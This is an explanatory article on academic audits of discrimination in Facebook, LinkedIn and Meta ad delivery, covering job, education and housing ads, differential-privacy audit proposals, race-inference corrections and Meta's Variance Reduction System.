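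The test also assumes that impressions are independent, which isn't fully true if the same person sees an ad twice. Only the platform can check how often that happened.

### Results

The table shows how many of the three runs for each pair had a statistically significant skew.

| Pair | Facebook, conversion | LinkedIn, conversion | Facebook, reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domino's and Instacart | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
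| Nvidia and Netflix | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Leith and Reeds | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

On Facebook, ads run with the conversion objective skewed in the same direction as the real workforces in all nine results. Instacart's ad reached a higher share of women than Domino's, Netflix's a higher share than Nvidia's, and Reeds's a higher share than Leith's. Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern, and if the jobs in each pair need the same qualifications, a search for qualified candidates is unlikely to explain it either.

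The audit doesn't show what caused the skew inside Facebook's system, though predictions of who would click are an obvious candidate.

The only significant LinkedIn result, for Leith and Reeds, was just over the threshold, with a Z-score of about 2.15. The paper calls this result the opposite of what the auditors expected, but also describes it as "more women for the Reeds ad", which is what they expected. The error may be in that description, since the Leith ad had the higher share of women in another LinkedIn run of the same pair, 52% compared with 46%, but that run isn't enough to confirm this.

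Either way, the exception means little, because nine independent tests at the 95% level have about a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The lack of skew in the other eight runs is only moderately reassuring, because the samples were small and gender was inferred indirectly. A large skew would probably have shown up, but a small one might not have.

An employer who chooses the conversion objective is asking for people likely to apply. If women are less likely to click on a certain ad, Facebook could argue that it was only following instructions. The auditors therefore repeated the Facebook runs with the "reach" objective, which is meant to show the ad to as many people in the audience as possible.

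The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine runs were still significantly skewed. This suggests that an employer who asks for conversions may worsen the skew, but that Facebook's own choices produce some of it regardless. Imana and colleagues hold the platform responsible for any discrimination under the reach objective.

It is less clear whether Facebook broke the law. The paper says that Facebook's algorithms "may be responsible for unlawful discriminatory outcomes", but acknowledges that Title VII might not apply to ad platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for content that advertisers publish, but lawyers could dispute whether this covers a platform's own delivery decisions.

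Three job pairs can show that Facebook skews some job ads for reasons other than qualifications, but not how common this is across the millions of ads it carries. More pairs would make the findings stronger, but the auditors had trouble finding them because few companies publish the gender breakdown of a particular job.

### Responses and recommendations

Facebook didn't dispute the findings in its public statement. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said the system uses many signals to show people ads that will interest them, and that "we understand the concerns raised in the report". The findings were more favorable to LinkedIn. Ashvin Kannan, a vice president of engineering there, said they matched the company's own review of its job ads, according to a Reuters report carried by Gadgets 360 (2021).

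Korolova told MIT Technology Review that Facebook's ad delivery had not noticeably changed since the 2019 study, and that the company hadn't taken up an offer of help. Facebook had earlier told the magazine that technical problems limited its progress. Sapiezynski replied that the company could switch off algorithmic delivery for housing, job and credit ads until it had solved them. In an interview with USC Viterbi, Imana also suggested switching it off for job ads as a short-term solution, and said that in the longer run Facebook could limit the difference between the shares of men and women who see an ad.

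The paper's recommendations are mostly about making audits easier. The auditors want platforms to publish more statistics on who sees ads, including breakdowns by gender and age, so that outsiders don't need workarounds like the county-based one. But detailed statistics can expose individual users, a problem Heidemann had also faced with network data.

LinkedIn's existing safeguards illustrate what the auditors want to replace. Besides hiding counties with few viewers, LinkedIn does not estimate the size of any audience under 300 people. The auditors got around this limit by asking for the sizes of two larger groups and subtracting one from the other. So the limit protected users less than it seemed to, and the missing counties made the audit less accurate.

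They recommend differential privacy instead, a mathematical guarantee that published statistics reveal little about any one person. Platforms usually provide it by adding a controlled amount of random noise. Because auditors can know how much noise to expect, they can allow for it in their statistical tests. The DNS paper of July 2021 also called for research on differential privacy as a way to share network data more widely.

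Time and money are also obstacles. The audit took several months to prepare and used nearly $5,000 in ads. Imana and colleagues suggest a discount for auditors, but note that ordinary advertisers might pose as auditors to get it. They also doubt that platforms have enough reason to make any of these changes voluntarily, and say the law may have to require them.

The paper was runner-up for the best student paper award at The Web Conference in April 2021, and publications including *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Verge* covered it. The auditors posted the ads and delivery figures on USC Information Sciences Institute's page *Research Outputs from Auditing for Discrimination in Job Ad Delivery*. The audit became the first of three studies in Imana's dissertation, which he defended in August 2023, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *congratulations to Basileal Imana for his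 PhD*.

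## Later audits of Meta and a proposal for access

The 2021 audit was slow and costly, though it covered only three pairs of jobs. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (first posted in 2022, published in 2023), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann argued that outsiders had nearly reached the limit of what they could learn this way and that platforms should let them test the algorithms directly.

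Outside auditors spend most of their effort ruling out other explanations. Latanya Sweeney found the first evidence of biased ad delivery in 2013, but researchers did not trace such bias to a platform's own algorithms until 2019. The methods auditors devise are also hard to reuse. The 2021 method, for example, relied on the gender makeup of particular companies' workforces, so it does not help in studying housing ads. Platforms can obstruct audits too. Facebook shut down accounts that New York University's Ad Observatory used for its research and threatened legal action against researchers who scraped its site.

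The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires platforms to let vetted researchers examine their algorithms, and a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, contained a similar requirement. Neither specified a way to do this without exposing users' data or the platforms' trade secrets.

### Testing relevance scores directly

Imana and colleagues proposed giving auditors access to relevance scores, the platform's predictions of how likely each user is to engage with a post or an ad. The scores reflect the platform's own judgment, before rival bids or the hours people spend online can affect who sees the ad. An audit would have four steps:

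1. The auditor recruits volunteers who disclose their race or gender and, for a job ad, their qualifications. The auditor then uploads the ad and a separate list of people for each group.
2. The platform calculates how relevant the ad is to each person, holding constant factors such as the time of day.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group received each score, adds random noise to the counts, and returns only the noisy counts.
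4. The auditor compares the groups. For a job ad, qualified women should be as likely as qualified men to receive any given score.

The auditor never sees the platform's code or any individual's score, which can reveal personal details. A high score for an ad about disability support, for example, suggests that the person is disabled or cares for someone who is.

The noise provides differential privacy. Let D₁ and D₂ be two versions of the list that differ by one person. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

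P(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) is in S)

When ε is small, the results are much the same with or without any one person on the list, so the auditor learns very little about that person. Each new question about the same people weakens the protection, so auditors would have a limited budget of questions. Imana and colleagues left open how to divide the budget and how often to renew it.

Noise also means that the auditor needs more people. Let α be the largest acceptable gap between groups at any score, δ the acceptable chance of error, A the number of groups and Y the number of possible scores. The number of qualified people that the auditor needs in each group is

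without noise: n ≥ (2/α²) × ln(2AY/δ)

with noise: n ≥ (8/α²) × ln(3AY/δ)

Most of the increase comes from reserving half of the margin for error for the noise. That leaves half for sampling error, and halving sampling error takes four times as many people. With two groups, 100 possible scores, 95% confidence and α = 0.2, the required sample rises from 450 people per group to 1,879. The increase is at most 6.34-fold.

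That α is lenient, though, because it allows a gap of 20 percentage points. Lowering it to 0.05 raises the requirement to about 30,000 qualified people per group, which would be hard to recruit. The formulas give numbers guaranteed to be enough, so a real audit might need fewer people. Still, recruitment looks like a bigger obstacle than privacy.

### Relying on the platform's cooperation

The plan works only if the platform runs the same algorithm for auditors as for everyone else and reports the results honestly. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption but think it is reasonable if the law requires the audits. They argue that a platform that cheated would risk heavy penalties and damage to its reputation, and that financial auditing is useful despite occasional fraud. They add that platforms can already detect many outside audits, because auditors publish their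 methods and often use the same voter lists.

Imana and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a company that was penalized for breaking the rules, in its case emissions regulations. But the case also gives reason for doubt, because Volkswagen's cars passed official tests for years with software that detected when a test was under way. Companies can also make honest mistakes, as when Facebook accidentally gave researchers faulty data, which undermined the studies that used it. The voluntary programs at Facebook and YouTube that Imana and colleagues cite as encouraging signs mostly offered public posts and videos, and no way to test the algorithms.

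It would be unwise to give up outside audits even if platforms agreed to the access proposal, partly because relevance scores can't reveal skew from budgets and competition between advertisers, which the 2019 Facebook study found to be substantial. Imana and colleagues left technical checks on a platform's honesty and a trial on a real platform for future work.

The proposal is a joint position, but it fits what Heidemann had argued alone in the 2014 keynote on sharing network data.

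### Ads for colleges

By 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, had begun to correct skew in housing, employment and credit ads, but not in education ads. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's next study, *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), was another black-box audit. It tested whether Meta showed ads for for-profit colleges to a larger share of Black users than ads for public universities. For-profit colleges have faced accusations of targeting racial minorities, and studies have found that their students earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere.

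The auditors chose schools that offered online degrees and admitted about half of their applicants or more, so that location and academic record would matter less. They ran the two ads in each pair at the same time for 24 hours, with a budget of $50 per ad. They conducted the experiments between April 2023 and April 2024.

Each audience had 15,000 Black and 15,000 White voters from North Carolina. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so the auditors inferred it from each viewer's media market, as they had inferred gender on LinkedIn from counties. They then repeated each test with the Black and White voters' markets swapped. They counted people instead of impressions, so nobody was counted more than once, as could happen in the 2021 audit.

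The first ads were neutral, with a logo or a campus picture and no faces. In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users, and in five the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| For-profit college (Black share of students) | Public university (Black share of students) | Runs with significant skew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strayer (79%) | Colorado State (7%) | 2 of 2 |
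| American InterContinental (29%) | Fort Hays State (2%) | 1 of 2 |
| Monroe (42%) | Arizona State (7%) | 2 of 2 |

The auditors then used images from the schools' own advertising. The for-profit colleges' ads more often featured Black faces and the public universities' ads more often featured White ones, so the auditors picked images to match. The skew grew for all three pairs. For Strayer and Colorado State, the gap in the Black share of viewers rose from 0.07 in one neutral run to 0.11 with the schools' images.

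#### Could brand familiarity explain it?

Strayer may be better known among Black users than Colorado State. Running the ads side by side doesn't control for this, because familiarity with Strayer affects only Strayer's ad. Imana and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried to limit it by avoiding elite schools and drawing large random samples from places with no special tie to the schools. However, they didn't measure how well people knew each school, so familiarity could account for some, perhaps much, of the skew in the neutral runs.

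Familiarity with the schools is a poor explanation for the increase with real images, because the schools' names were the same in both sets of ads. Even where familiarity does matter, the skew remains. Black users may know a for-profit college better because it has advertised to them more, and an algorithm that learns from their clicks will keep sending them its ads. Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a large enough racial difference in outcomes can support a claim of discrimination whatever its cause, and the burden of justifying the difference then shifts to the platform. Imana and colleagues think Meta could be liable on this basis, but they don't consider it settled that education law applies to ad platforms.

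The auditors also ran ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. All three ads had a larger share of Black users in their audiences than the ads for the public universities, and two of the differences were significant. DeVry's audience was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. These ads used the schools' own images, so the result reflects both the advertisers' choices and Meta's.

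### When auditors have to guess race

The voter-list method works in only a handful of states because few record voters' race. Elsewhere auditors have to infer it, often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from surname and location. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied how wrong guesses affect an audit. In their model, errors can only hide skew, though they had expected errors to exaggerate it in some cases as well.

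As an illustration, suppose that an audience is half Black and half White, and that 20% of each group have the wrong label. One ad's viewers are 60% Black and the other's are 50% Black, a true difference of 10 points. For the first ad, the auditor would count as Black 80% of the Black viewers and 20% of the White viewers:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

The same calculation gives 50% for the second ad. The difference now appears to be 6 points, which an auditor running a small audit could easily dismiss as chance. If there were no true difference, the errors would affect both ads equally and the audit would correctly find none.

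Real error rates can be much higher. With a 50% probability cutoff, about half of the people BISG classed as Black in a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters were not Black, and about 14% of those it classed as White were Black. At those rates, a true difference of 10 points would appear as less than 4.

To correct for wrong race labels, the auditor first estimates the error rates from a list that does record race. The platform reports how many people labeled Black and how many labeled White saw each ad. The auditor can use those two numbers to calculate how widely the platform delivered the ad and how strongly it favored one group. The auditor can then estimate how many viewers had the wrong label, adjust the totals and run the usual Z-test.

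In simulations, the correction detected skew that the uncorrected test missed, particularly when the skew or the sample was small. The simulations assumed that the algorithm responds to people's true race, for instance through behavior that correlates with it. If it responded to surnames or neighborhoods instead, the errors might have a different effect. Scaling up a measured gap also scales up any part of it due to chance, so auditors should be cautious about barely significant corrected results.

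### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta itself uses BISG in its Variance Reduction System (VRS), which it built under a lawsuit settlement. The US government sued Meta on June 21, 2022 for discrimination in housing ads, including in the algorithms that decide who sees them, and a court approved the settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to develop VRS. Meta launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023 and voluntarily extended it to employment and credit ads later that year.

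For each demographic group, VRS compares two shares. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all ad impressions that people in the ad's target audience received over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of impressions for the ad in question. The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If the eligible ratios are 50% men and 50% women but the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. While the ad runs, VRS keeps measuring the variance and raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to reduce it. The advertiser doesn't see these changes.

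The settlement requires the variance by gender to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and the variance by estimated race to be no more than 10% for 81% of them. Guidehouse, an outside reviewer that Meta pays, checks compliance using totals that Meta supplies. According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the first review found that VRS met the agreed standards.

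Meta could meet those standards without showing housing ads to more people. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Meta could also meet the targets while exempting its largest campaigns. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. The settlement leaves this loophole open, but the researchers don't claim that Meta uses it.

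#### Did skew fall?

To test VRS, the researchers ran two copies of each ad and declared one of them a housing ad, which turns VRS on. They used no real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label those. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers tested each ad for race and gender on three audiences, making 36 pairs, and spent $20 on each copy.

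The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without VRS, but with VRS it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender had less room to fall, because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without VRS.

Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivery of the ads with VRS turned on. Those ads were then bound to look fairly close to the benchmark, which makes the race result a little less impressive. But the raw figures are also evidence of a real effect, since the hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without VRS and about 43–44% with it.

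VRS had much less effect when the researchers declared the same hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad. Its audience was then 55–60% Black, and the variance stayed above 10%. The settlement's targets don't apply to these categories, so Meta may be using looser targets. The researchers tested only one ad on three audiences, but the result suggests that VRS may not protect job seekers as well as it protects people looking for housing.

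#### Who pays for it?

On average, turning VRS on reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, since each copy had the same budget. The two copies ran on separate audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so differences in competition from other advertisers may have affected individual pairs.

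In four of the six hair-product tests, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups compared. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down", because the groups become more equal without either gaining. They later corrected an error in the published figures for men, but the correction didn't change their conclusions.

They also tried a simpler method, replacing one $20 campaign that used VRS with four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal exposure, and most advertisers couldn't do this themselves because they don't know the race of their audience. But Meta already estimates race for VRS and could split the budget for them. The experiment is good evidence that Meta could reduce skew while losing less reach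 than it does with VRS.

### Follow-up work and the status of VRS

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), by two Cornell researchers outside Heidemann's group, adapted budget splitting for a real campaign. The researchers worked with a state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but its ads had gone disproportionately to users whom Google labeled male.

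A simple split between men and women would have left out everyone whose gender Google couldn't infer, and Google doesn't let advertisers target that group directly. Corpus and Koenecke designed a split that kept these users in the campaign. It reduced the skew and cost less than targeting by gender alone.

According to the Justice Department, the court would oversee Meta under the settlement until June 27, 2026. It is unconfirmed whether Meta has kept VRS running since then.
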